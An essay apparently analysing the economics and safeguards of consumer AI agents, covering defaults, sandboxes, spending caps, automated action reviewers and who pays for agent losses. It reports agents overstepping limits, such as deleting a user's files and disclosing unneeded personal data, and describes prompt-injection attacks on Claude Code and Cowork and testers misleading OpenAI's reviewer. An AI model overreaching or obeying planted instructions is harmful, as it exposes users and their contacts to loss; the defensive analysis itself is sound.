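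Waiting periods give people time to reconsider. In a six-week field trial with 28 Facebook users, Yang Wang and colleagues (2014) tested a short countdown before a post went out. Participants found the delay useful but annoying. A simple reminder of who would see the post could prevent unintended disclosures without much burden. *The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026) proposes "strategic friction" for AI tools and describes a programme of experiments, but reports no results. Nobody seems to have published a trial of a waiting period for connecting an account to an agent.

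A planning prompt is a request to decide when to do something. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) tested planning prompts at a company that offered its employees free flu vaccinations. About 33% of employees who received only the clinic times got vaccinated, compared with about 37% of those who were also invited to write down a date and time. Reviewing an agent's settings is a similar one-time task, but it has no scheduled times or deadline, so the effect could be smaller.

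Commitment devices go further by restricting what people can do later. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who were offered the account were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't. The effect persisted in a surprise test after a year.

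In Yan's experiment with a consumer agent, a "never" rule was a commitment of this kind. It was similarly unpopular, and participants chose it for only 16 of their 140 rules, but it blocked all 31 overreaching actions it covered. Most people chose "ask" instead, and the group with rules blocked less overreach than the group that had to approve every action. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they didn't reliably save time once setup was included. Yan put some later recruits straight into the group with rules, so the comparison was not fully randomised.

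### Defaults

Two-step verification asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code or a tap on a phone, when someone logs in with a password. It protects people well, but few turn it on. In 2018, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. In 2021, Google began turning it on automatically. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reports that the company had enrolled more than 150 million people and seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users".

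This result is rare and valuable because the 50% decrease measures something close to harm, rather than just a change in settings like the 150 million enrolments. But Google doesn't explain how it calculated the decrease. Kim's wording suggests that it compared the same accounts before and after enrolment, whereas 9to5Google (2022) quotes the company as comparing them with accounts it had not enrolled. If Google compared two groups, they may have differed from the start. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) notes that Google enrolled accounts that were already suitably configured, and their owners may have been more careful than average. A before-and-after comparison would avoid this problem, but the decrease might then reflect a general fall in attacks rather than an effect of the default.

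Google also doesn't say how many people turned the feature off or got locked out of their accounts. Some reduction is still very plausible, because a stolen password alone no longer lets an attacker in, even if the owner isn't paying attention.

Apple's tracking prompt changed a default too. Before April 2021, an iPhone app could track users across other companies' apps and websites unless they found the setting that limited this. Since then, apps have had to ask permission, and tracking stays off unless the user agrees. Estimates of how many people agree vary widely by method, but most are below half. Knowledge at Wharton mentions a related paper that linked Apple's policy to fewer complaints of financial fraud, as evidence of reduced harm.

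Experiments with cookie banners show how much a default can matter. Christine Utz and colleagues (2019) tested different consent notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that if tracking stayed off until people actively chose it, fewer than 0.1% would consent to third-party cookies. Yet when Farronato and colleagues gave US users a banner that made accepting and rejecting equally easy, 61% accepted all cookies during normal browsing. The countries and banners differed, but the gap probably exists mainly because most people ignore a notice if they can. Neither figure is a good measure of how many people want tracking.

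Farronato and colleagues also measured the effects of several design tricks separately. Hiding the "reject" option behind an extra click reduced rejections by 17.8% on sites that participants visited for the study and by 9.4% during normal browsing. Putting "accept" first raised acceptance by at most 3.8%, and graying out the other buttons raised it by less than 2%. Showing banners as often as every 10 minutes, rather than every 60, had no significant effect on choices over the week, so there was no sign of fatigue at that pace.

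An extra click therefore changed decisions about cookies but apparently not about malware warnings. People who click past a malware warning want to see the page, and another click is little extra effort. Many people care little about cookies either way, so a click can be enough to change what they choose. If agents are similar, an extra step before connecting an inbox won't stop someone who wants her trip booked, but an extra step before opting out of training could keep many people from doing it.

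### How the interventions compare

The table lists the main results in rough order of how much protection they offered. The studies measured different things, so the order is partly a judgement.

| Intervention | Outcome measured | Effect | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-page malware warning (Akhawe and Felt) | Visits to dangerous sites | Stopped 77–93% | About two months |
| Automatic two-step verification (Kim) | Compromised accounts | 50% fewer, with an unclear comparison | About a year at most |
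| Interrupting alerts in an agent (Li and colleagues) | Noticing a deception | 25.0%, against 8.6% with a disclaimer | One session |
| App privacy labels (Bian and colleagues) | Downloads | 14% fewer | From December 2020 |
| Marks on doubtful chatbot answers (Elangovan and colleagues) | Checking or challenging an answer | 10.8%, against 8.7%; not significant | One week |
| Standing rules for an agent (Yan) | Overreach blocked | 20.1 points less than with approval of every action | One session |

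The model of delegation predicts that information helps people who underestimate a risk, and that making protection easier and defaults safer helps people who put off protecting themselves. The evidence shows that general information did little, but a specific and reliable warning about the page in front of them made most people turn back. This fits the earlier finding that people say in surveys that they worry about AI but overlook the particular sentence or email that could hurt them.

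However, it is hard to make an agent's warnings as reliable as malware warnings, because browser makers keep a list of dangerous sites that is almost always right, and nobody has an equally reliable list of dangerous emails or bookings. An agent's warnings will probably be wrong more often, like certificate warnings, or hard to check, like the alerts about trips.

The evidence on effort is weaker. Small amounts of effort changed the choices of people who were nearly indifferent, as the model predicts, but no trial has varied how long it takes to review an agent's settings. The model's prediction that a procrastinator will act at once when the effort is valued at less than $7 is therefore untested.

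Defaults had large effects on settings, and Google's figures suggest a large effect on harm too. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 publications on nudges and found that changing the structure of a choice, for example with a default, worked better than providing information or helping people follow through on their intentions. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for unpublished null results, the average effect of information and of help with intentions fell to about zero, and the evidence on structure became inconclusive. Published trials of small prompts and reminders, including those above, may therefore overstate their effects.

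### When a default overrides an informed choice

A default can impose a choice on people who would have decided differently if they had thought about it. Since many never change it, they may lose something they wanted without noticing. The cookie experiment supports this objection. Farronato and colleagues estimated that, among banners that ask on each site, users did best with one that showed every option clearly and treated closing it as acceptance. They did slightly worse with the European approach, which treats closing the banner as refusal. Most people accepted cookies when both options were equally easy, so a protective default went against what many of them would have chosen.

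The usual reply is that some default is unavoidable. When a user closes a banner, the website must either track her or not. Often the default doesn't override an informed choice, because she hasn't made one. In the same experiment, 52.2% of participants believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, but most US websites treat it as acceptance.

People who care can also change a default if the company makes that easy. Firefox's certificate warning had a box, ticked by default, that made the browser remember the exception permanently. Users unticked it 21.3% of the time, even though they had already decided to look at the page.

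Where people's preferences differ, a company could make everyone choose once instead of choosing for them. Farronato and colleagues estimated that a single browser setting would be worth $3.70 per user per week more than the best banner, mostly because it would save people from answering the same question on every site. But one choice for everything suits agents less well than cookies, because a person may be happy for an agent to read her travel bookings but not her medical letters.

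The cookie estimates also leave out effects on other people, which are larger for an inbox than for cookies. If the traveller's agent can read only the past month's messages by default, she may have to change a setting to find an old hotel receipt, but the default also protects years of messages from friends and colleagues who were not asked whether the agent could read them.

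## Product limits that reduce harm without relying on the user's attention

If the traveller's agent can read only the past month's email, her older messages are safe from it even if she never thinks about them. In the model of delegation, limits like this lower the chance of a loss (p) or its size (L), so a decision made carelessly can still be reasonable. Warnings and information are instead meant to raise θ, the share of the risk that a user takes into account.

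In the earlier example, a user accepted a 0.3% chance of losing $2,000, an expected loss of $6, to save $5 worth of effort. Suppose the $2,000 was money the agent might spend, and a spending cap limited the agent to the traveller's $1,500 budget. The expected loss would fall to $4.50, less than the value of the effort saved, so delegating would be worthwhile even if she knew nothing about the risk.

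### A separate computer and narrower access

Muse and dots each run on a computer in the cloud, so they can't delete files on the traveller's laptop the way an OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta employee's files. Meta's *Introducing Muse* adds that no other user's agent can reach a person's machine. But the traveller has to upload anything on her laptop that the agent needs, such as a scan of her passport. A separate computer also doesn't protect the accounts she connects to it, such as her inbox, which was never on the laptop.

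The best evidence for hard boundaries comes from an exercise described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. One of the company's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that hid a harmful step, and Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic's other defences depend on what the user wants, and here the user appeared to have asked for the harmful step. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped it.

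An isolated agent still needs some external connections, and data can leave through them. Outside researchers showed Anthropic that a malicious file could make Cowork, its agent for office work, send a user's files to a stranger through a service that Cowork needed in order to run. This was possible even though the isolation worked as designed. Anthropic has closed that route, but the traveller's agent needs many such connections because it has to reach airlines, hotels and her email provider.

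Narrower access reduces what an attacker or an overreaching agent can get at. If she lets the agent read email but not send it, it can't write to her manager, and she has to email her cousin herself. She could go further by forwarding the four relevant emails to a new account and connecting only that one. This would take a few minutes and keep her payslips, her doctor's letter and her password resets out of reach, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent that finds things for her.

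Access that expires after a task takes less effort from the user. In the earlier example, leaving the inbox connected for a year after the trip added $48 to the expected loss. If the permission ended when the traveler got home, she would avoid that added loss without having to remember to disconnect the inbox, though she would have to reconnect it before her next trip. She would still be exposed during the trip, when an attacker could copy the inbox in minutes.

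### Cards that work once and caps on spending

Muse pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Stripe says each single-use card works only for the purchase the user approved. If a fraudulent hotel site stores the number, it can't charge the user again. The inconvenience is small, although some hotels want to see the card at check-in.

The single-use card doesn't cover every purchase. At more than a million businesses that accept Link directly, Muse uses the customer's saved payment method. According to Stripe, Muse never sees the underlying payment details in either case, and the customer approves the total each time. That approval relies on her attention, and the total may not reveal a mistake such as a flight booked for Saturday instead of Friday at the same fare.

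A spending cap limits the damage from purchases she didn't examine. With a cap of $1,500, the agent can't buy a $4,000 business-class ticket, but it can still buy a $1,400 one for the wrong weekend. If the only suitable flight and room come to $1,540, the agent has to stop and wait, perhaps overnight, while the fare goes up. A lower cap protects her better but stops the agent more often. Neither a cap nor a single-use card protects her data.

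### Drafts and undo

The agent could leave its email to the cousin in the user's drafts folder instead of sending it. The computer science students who watched OpenClaw email a professor wanted something like this. A draft prevents mistaken messages and some disclosures, but the user has to come back and press send, and the agent can't exchange messages with a hotel while she sleeps.

Saving an agent's emails as drafts still relies partly on the user's attention, since many people who read an agent's drafts have missed details they would have wanted to keep private. But if a user is booking a flight, an unsent email to her cousin doesn't hold up the booking, so she has less reason to rush than she would with a permission prompt. If she forgets about the email, it isn't sent.

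Undo can reverse some mistakes if the user notices them in time, but it can't retrieve emails that someone has already copied. US rules generally let people who book directly with an airline at least a week before departure cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, or hold the fare for that long without paying. A user whose agent books the wrong weekend may therefore lose nothing if she notices within a day. After that, she needs a flexible fare, which usually costs more. For files, Cowork offers a setting that lets the agent read and change documents but not delete them. The agent could still overwrite a document with nonsense unless the old version is saved.

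### A second system that checks actions

A simple limit can stop the agent from emailing anyone, but it can't tell a sensible email from a foolish one. Companies therefore add a second AI system that reviews actions before they happen. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because it optimises the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle.

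In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 720 tried to reach outside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and asked the user about the other three. A user approving actions by hand would have faced 720 prompts.

On OpenAI's own artificial tests, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of actions that overreached. It also rejected 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection, counting only the most serious outcomes, such as the theft of secrets. With deletion and tampering included, the figure is 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor. Anthropic's similar check stopped 89% of planted commands. OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving actions, and the company warns that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

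These tests involved programming. A reviewer would delay the traveller briefly and occasionally block an action wrongly. It might well stop her agent from sending payslips to a hotel, because the trip doesn't require that. It probably wouldn't stop a booking for the wrong weekend, since she did ask for a flight to Lisbon.

### What Meta and OpenAI describe, and what outsiders have tested

The table compares the two products as their makers describe them. The details about dots come from OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) and Keverenge's report on the launch.

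| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Own virtual machine, called Secure VM | Own cloud computer and browser |
| Second check | Sentinel, a separate agent that controls everything leaving the machine | A separate check before a dot acts |
| User's own limits | Separate permission to read and to send, for services such as email | Custom Rules that require approval for an action or block it |
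| Buying | User approves the total; card details stay hidden | User sees the order and approves it |
| Passwords | Muse can use stored passwords but not see them | Only the user can change a password |
| Record of work | List of everything Muse has done and plans to do | Activity view, where the user can redirect work |

Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers an outgoing action and asks the user if none does. Meta separates it from Muse at the system level, and its questions reach the user without passing through the model, so a manipulated agent can't reword them. But a broad permission can cover a risky action. The man in Toronto had let Muse answer messages about his keyboard without asking him, so a reply inviting a buyer to his building may have counted as permitted.

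With dots, a user can block an action outright. In Yan's experiment, rules of this kind stopped every overreaching action they covered, but few people chose them. The nearest equivalent in Muse is to withhold permission to send or to leave the service unconnected, which is less precise.

Meta also devised the Agents Rule of Two, which an agent breaks if it books the whole trip. Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of harm "deterministically", meaning that the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Without that protection, the traveller has to rely on Sentinel's judgement and her own.

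None of these limits applies to the provider. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) cites a WIRED report that Meta could technically get into a user's Secure VM, though company policy forbids it. Meta has announced a confidential version that would encrypt the machine with a key only the user holds, so users would no longer have to rely on that policy.

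Outside researchers have found individual flaws in Muse, such as the virtual-machine flaw in September, but there seems to be no published independent test of either product as a whole. The closest thing to a systematic test is an academic study of eight older browser agents, including ChatGPT agent, the predecessor of dots. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* reports that the study found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least one in each agent.

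Some of these agents had removed protections that browsers already provide. Six of the eight gave no warning when the researchers sent them to a test page that browsers recognise as a password-stealing site. Most people turn back when they see such a warning. Four of the eight accepted all cookies in at least one test, even though a button to refuse them was just as easy to reach. Three gave websites personal details that the task didn't require, and one tried to submit a credit card number. A wallet that hides the card number from the agent should prevent that last mistake, but not the disclosure of an address or a date of birth.

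Independent figures on prompt injection, such as Gray Swan's range of 2.3% to 94.3%, cover models, not whole products. Anthropic, which sells Claude Opus 4.7, reports the model's results on another test that Gray Swan designed. Single attacks on this older model succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and attackers who had 100 attempts and could adapt succeeded 5–6% of the time.

The higher figure is more relevant to an inbox because an attacker can easily send another email. It is also the reason to combine a resistant model with hard limits. If an attack gets through, the agent still can't spend more than the cap or read an account that isn't connected.

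### What people do when limits get in the way

The surest protection against prompt injection is an agent that can't act, and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode comes close to that. It switches off live browsing, agent mode and a research feature to stop attackers from stealing data, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Someone who handles secrets at work may accept those limits, but the traveller would leave the mode off because she couldn't book her trip with it on.

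Most data on how users respond to less drastic limits comes from programmers. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex's standard restrictions frustrated users, whose workarounds left them less safe than the designers intended. Some switched to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox blocks nothing, and others wrote rules that allowed far too much. Within OpenAI, where employees should understand the danger better than most people, "a sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. Most Claude Code users had also loosened its checks at some point.

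A limit can therefore do more harm than good, even if it works for everyone who keeps it. Suppose it halves the expected loss for those users, but the people it annoys switch to full access, where the expected loss is three times what it was before the limit existed. The benefit disappears once one user in five switches:

0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 3 = 1

The numbers are made up, but they show why a designer should count the people who leave as well as the attacks that fail.

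There is less evidence that people move to a less restricted product. OpenClaw had few built-in limits and plenty of warnings, and it attracted many users, so some people are clearly willing to use such a product. But it came out before Muse and dots, so its early users hadn't left those products for it.

Companies also loosen limits. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, so customers couldn't use the agent when the machine failed to start. The company then moved the part that plans the work and replies to the user outside the machine, but kept code execution inside. It says this reduced security only slightly. The isolation also blocked the software that business customers use to monitor their computers, which bothered some of them.

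Permission menus affect how easily a frustrated user can remove a limit. OpenAI labels ChatGPT's "Allow all actions" setting as carrying elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. Grok Bot users can choose "Always allow" on some approval cards, though not in group chats, according to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*. These cards offer a lasting permission when people most want to get on with the task, and a present-biased user would find that hard to resist. A button that allowed the action only for the rest of the task would be just as convenient and would then expire.

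Users are more likely to keep a limit that saves them trouble. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it could work without asking, permission prompts fell by 84%. OpenAI's automated reviewer interrupts people about 200 times less often than manual approval, and by April most of the company's own use of the Codex desktop app used this reviewer. Both figures come from the companies and measure interruptions, not harm, but they suggest that people will keep a restriction if removing it would slow their work.

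### Whether safer agents lead people to take more risk

A limit that users leave on could still fail if it encouraged them to delegate more. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument of this kind about car safety rules in 1975. US law had begun to require seat belts, stronger windscreens and other safety devices, and engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman argued that the rules hadn't reduced deaths, partly because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. In some of his data, deaths inside cars fell but pedestrian deaths rose.

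Later research supports a weaker claim, that drivers respond to some safety measures by taking more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied seat-belt laws across the United States and found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. But when Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) followed a fleet of Munich taxis, some with anti-lock brakes and some without, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers took more risks.

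James Hedlund, reviewing studies of risk compensation in 2000, suggested that people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks mainly when they notice it and have something to gain. A driver can feel better brakes and use them to arrive sooner, but won't notice a collapsible steering column until a crash. By this reasoning, a virtual machine should cause little compensation because nothing about it shows on the screen, though advertising it might cause more.

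No study seems to have measured whether people hand agents more tasks or more access because of a safeguard. Several results suggest that they do, but none proves it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who missed an agent's deception often trusted it more after seeing warnings. Business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, but that could be because they were interrupted less, not because they felt safer.

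The clearest case is Anthropic, which writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. It attributes the change partly to better safeguards, and accepts that the possible damage has grown as the chance of failure has fallen. People who had studied the risk made this choice deliberately, unlike a driver who speeds up without thinking.

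Users would have to delegate many more tasks to cancel the benefit of a good safeguard. If a user gives her agent n tasks a month, her expected loss is n × p × L, so when a safeguard halves p, n must double to restore the original loss. In the earlier example, 40 tasks a month at ten cents of expected loss each came to $4. Halving the risk lowers this to $2, and she would have to delegate 80 tasks to bring it back to $4. If she delegated 25% more, as the auto mode customers did, the total would be $2.50.

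Extra delegation offsets a weak safeguard much sooner than a strong one. If a safeguard cuts the risk per task by 10%, total risk returns to its original level once the user delegates 11% more tasks, whereas a 90% cut keeps total risk lower until the user delegates ten times as many.

She might also give the agent tasks with more at stake. With the risk halved, 60 tasks a month with a third more to lose on each would bring her back to $4. Because the harm from a copied inbox depends mostly on what it contains, connecting a bank account and a health app could double her possible loss even if she gave the agent no extra tasks.

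Suppose a safeguard halves the expected loss per task from ten cents to five, and a user responds by delegating 80 tasks instead of 40. Her total expected loss is still $4, but if she understands the risk, she gets the benefit of 40 more tasks. She used to turn down tasks worth less than ten cents to her and now accepts any worth more than five, so the extra tasks bring her at least $2 in benefits for $2 in added risk. If she had always ignored the risk, halving it gives her no reason to delegate more, so she keeps the whole improvement. The worst case is a user who was wary before and takes a modest safeguard to mean that the agent is now safe.

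The traveller's contacts, such as the cousin whose address is in her inbox, are like Peltzman's pedestrians. They face a risk that depends on how much she delegates, but they save no time themselves.

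## Who pays when an agent causes a loss

The cousin can lose money through an agent she never chose to use. Suppose a planted instruction makes the traveller's agent email her, saying that the hotel in Lisbon has refused the traveller's card and asking for $600. The email mentions the right wedding and comes from the traveller's real address, so checking the sender won't reveal the fraud.

That loss is an externality, so neither the traveller nor the company has much reason to prevent it unless they have to pay for it. They also have less reason to prevent the traveller's own losses when she underestimates them. The rules on who pays therefore affect how much access people give agents and how soon companies release them.

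### What one inbox reveals about other people

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how people who share data with online platforms also reveal information about others. Once other people have revealed someone's information, she has less reason to protect it and will accept a lower price for it, so people share too much data and are paid too little for it.

Suppose the cousin would lose $10 if a company learned everything in her messages, and an agent is worth $4 to her, so she doesn't connect her inbox. But if the traveller and a few other relatives have already connected theirs, the company may know most of it anyway, and keeping her inbox private may save her only $3. She then connects it too, which exposes more about the relatives. An observer would conclude that she values her privacy at less than $4.

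Competition doesn't solve this problem, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that it can make people worse off. They propose having a mediator handle the sharing, and they identify conditions under which closing the data market would be an improvement.

The model fits the provider's own use of data better than it fits theft. A provider that learns from connected inboxes certainly learns something about the cousin, but an attacker learns about her only if the traveller's inbox leaks. A 0.2% chance of a leak in a month would barely reduce her reason to protect her own inbox.

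### Whether an agent's purchase counts as authorised

US law protects people well when a thief uses their payment details. For credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. For debit cards and bank transfers, the limits in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* depend on how quickly the customer reports the problem:

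- She loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is lost or stolen.
- She loses at most $500 if she takes longer than that.
- If she hasn't reported an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, she can lose any amount to later transfers that a report would have prevented.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. A bank can't charge a customer more for writing her PIN on her card (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). The card networks usually go further and charge her nothing.

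All of this applies only to *unauthorised* payments. A credit card payment is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A cardholder who lends her card to a relative is liable for the relative's overspending until she tells the card issuer that the relative may no longer use it. The debit rules have a similar exception for payments by anyone the customer gave an "access device", a term the CFPB defines broadly enough to include a code.

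The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, says in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that it is "at best, unclear" how these rules apply to an AI agent. Lawyers and bankers at the group's symposium disagreed about whether the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, covers software.

When an agent exceeds its instructions, how the law classifies it may make little difference to the user. She pays for its mistakes if the law treats it like the relative with the borrowed card, and she also pays if the law treats it as a tool, because she has then made the purchase herself. To claim that a payment was unauthorised, she must also have received no benefit from it. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case in which a man had taken $25 a month to let someone else use his account. He could not claim that the use was unauthorised,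 because he had benefited from it. A ticket in the traveller's own name, even for the wrong weekend, might also count as a benefit.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. A credit card payment counts as unauthorised if someone initiated it through fraud, which should help the traveller. But the fraudster deceived her agent, not her, and the agent had her permission to buy things.

| Loss | Who probably bears it in the US | Reason |
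|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the traveller's card number | Her bank or the shop | Her liability is $50 or less |
| A planted instruction makes the agent buy from a fraudster | Unsettled | The fraudster deceived the agent, which had permission to buy |
| The agent books the wrong weekend | The traveller | She gave it authority, and the ticket is hers |
| Someone copies her inbox | The traveller and her contacts | The payment rules cover only payments |
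| Her cousin sends $600 to a fraudster | The cousin | She made the transfer herself |

The purchase prompt may leave the traveller worse off. When Muse buys something through Link, she approves the total, and her bank could later use that approval as evidence that she authorised the purchase. Attention to prompts fades, as Anthropic's testers showed, so a prompt can give her little protection and still leave her with the bill. When Stripe announced Link for Muse, it did not promise a refund if the agent buys the wrong thing.

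She could also sue the provider. But the Consumer Bankers Association reports that people at its symposium doubted many consumers would sue over small sums, because legal costs are high and most online services' terms send disputes to private arbitration.

### The EU, the UK and the banks' warning

Under PSD2, the EU's payment services law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form she agreed with her bank or other payment provider, according to the law firm Ashurst. It is unclear whether setting up an agent counts as consent to a later purchase she hasn't seen. If the payment is unauthorised, she normally gets her money back, though she may have to cover up to €50 if she lost her card, and more if she was grossly negligent.

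British law has the same origin and a similar gap. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons, another law firm, thinks the central difficulty is deciding when an agent has exceeded the payer's authority, either because it made something up or because it pursued its goal too far. On 14 July 2026 HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, opened a consultation on whether the rules on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026), but it does not itself change the law. General consumer law already applies, as the competition authority confirmed in March, according to the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

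The government has a commercial reason to settle who pays. In its plan for AI in financial services, it names uncertainty over liability as a material barrier to adoption, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* Clearer protection might therefore lead more people to delegate, as well as compensate those who lose money.

Since October 2024, an unusual British rule has required banks to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer, even though the customer authorised the payment. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might allocate losses from agents in a similar way. This approach suits prompt injection, where a fraudster tricks the agent, but not a booking for the wrong weekend, where there is no fraudster. The British rule would probably have helped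 the cousin if she had sent the $600 by bank transfer within the UK, whereas US law treats a transfer she made herself as authorised.

Banks expect customers to turn to them when something goes wrong. On 22 September 2026, six of them, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, published a joint warning that agents were developing faster than consumer protection. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes their report: "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests." The banks worry that agents will type card details straight into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a purchase and explain how agents make decisions.

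The banks have a financial interest here, because they pay for many disputes and would lose fees if agents paid some other way. But their second worry is plausible. Shops pay fees to accept cards, and those fees help fund refunds. An agent looking for the lowest price could choose a cheaper payment method, such as a digital currency, and the Consumer Bankers Association sees no guarantee that new methods will offer the same protection. The traveller would see the lower price immediately, but she would learn that she couldn't get a refund only if she needed one.

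### How liability changes the release date

In the release-delay example, waiting a month prevented $40 million of users' losses but cost the company $15 million in profit. If the company must repay half of all losses, waiting saves it $20 million in repayments. Users would bear the other $20 million, and with β = 0.7 and θ = 0.25 they value avoiding that loss at $3.5 million. The total of $23.5 million exceeds the $15 million in lost profit, so the company waits.

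The table gives the result for other shares. With a rival, waiting costs the company $25 million.

| Share of losses the company repays | Repayments it saves by waiting | Value users place on the rest | Total | Waits, no rival? | Waits, with a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $7 million | $7 million | No | No |
| 25% | $10 million | $5.25 million | $15.25 million | Yes, barely | No |
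| 50% | $20 million | $3.5 million | $23.5 million | Yes | No |
| 75% | $30 million | $1.75 million | $31.75 million | Yes | Yes |

Repaying half the loss is therefore not quite enough when a rival is ready to take customers. But if the law makes every company repay half, the rival has the same reason to wait, and fewer customers leave. A company that offers the same guarantee on its own doesn't get that benefit.

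If users were patient and fully informed, liability would make no difference to the decision. They would count their half of the losses at the full $20 million, so the total would be $40 million however the losses were divided. Liability matters because it moves a cost from people who underestimate it to a company that can hire someone to calculate it. It matters even more for harm to contacts, which users may count as close to nothing.

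Cash machines provide some evidence that liability works this way. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* begins by comparing how different countries handled disputed withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or refund her. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer generally had to prove the bank wrong, which she could hardly ever do. Anderson reported that banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had less fraud. The countries differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that liability was the cause, but the banks behaved as the model predicts.

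### Whether protected users take less care

Economists use the term *moral hazard* for the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. It could affect how much people delegate and how carefully they do it.

In the model's first example, a patient, well-informed user turned down a $5 benefit because it came with a $6 expected loss. If the company repays half the loss, she expects to lose only $3 and accepts, although the total expected loss is still $6. A company could correct this by adding the cost of repayments to its price, but that is difficult for a product with a free tier.

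Repayment also gives her less reason to review her agent's settings. The review took $10 of effort and saved her $36 a year. If the company repays half of her losses, the review saves her $18, so it is still worthwhile. If the company repays more than about 72%, the review saves her less than the $10 of effort it takes.

However, covering people's losses can only reduce care that they would otherwise take. The naive user with the same settings never reviewed them, even when she bore the whole loss, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted commands. People also have reasons other than money to be careful, since a refund doesn't restore private photos or the hours spent on the phone to a bank.

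The British reimbursement rule tests this objection on a large scale. Banks had warned that it would make customers careless. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, there were about 8% fewer of these scams in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, before the rule began, though the amount stolen rose by about 12%. A surge in carelessness should have produced more cases, but banks also had a new reason to stop suspicious payments, which could have hidden some of the effect. Many banks had also already been refunding victims under a voluntary code. Customers can still lose money under the rule, because banks may deduct up to £100 from a claim and refuse customers who were grossly negligent.

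A similar deduction could work for agents. Gross negligence would be harder to define, because a company could argue that anyone who connected their whole inbox was negligent, even though the company designed the product to work that way.

### Useful products, small companies and missing proof

Liability can also make a company wait too long. Suppose that, after the first month of work, a second month would prevent another $20 million of losses. The delay would cost the company $15 million in profit and users $10 million in lost convenience, a total of $25 million, so it would be better to release the agent. A company that had to repay every loss would wait anyway, because it would compare the $20 million only with its own $15 million and ignore what its users lose.

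A company that repaid half would release the agent, because it would save $10 million in repayments and users would value the rest at only $1.75 million. Half liability gives the better result in both months, but only because of the numbers in the example.

The Institute for Law & AI considers this effect on innovation the strongest argument against strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. The Institute replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a good answer for a product whose maker collects most of its value, but a weaker one for an agent that is free to use and saves users far more than it earns its developer.

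Large companies can also absorb claims that would bankrupt a small one. The risk of such a claim might keep careful newcomers out of the market, yet it may do too little to deter careless ones, because a company with $1 million can't pay a $20 million claim and needn't plan for the other $19 million. Developers who give software away, as OpenClaw's did, may have no income from it to pay claims.

Insurance could help small companies, and it might also reveal differences in quality that consumers can't see. Few consumers will read Gray Swan's scores, but an insurer with money at stake has good reason to, and could charge more to cover an agent that often cheats. But in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Such claims are hard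 to insure because one flaw in a popular model could affect millions of users on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

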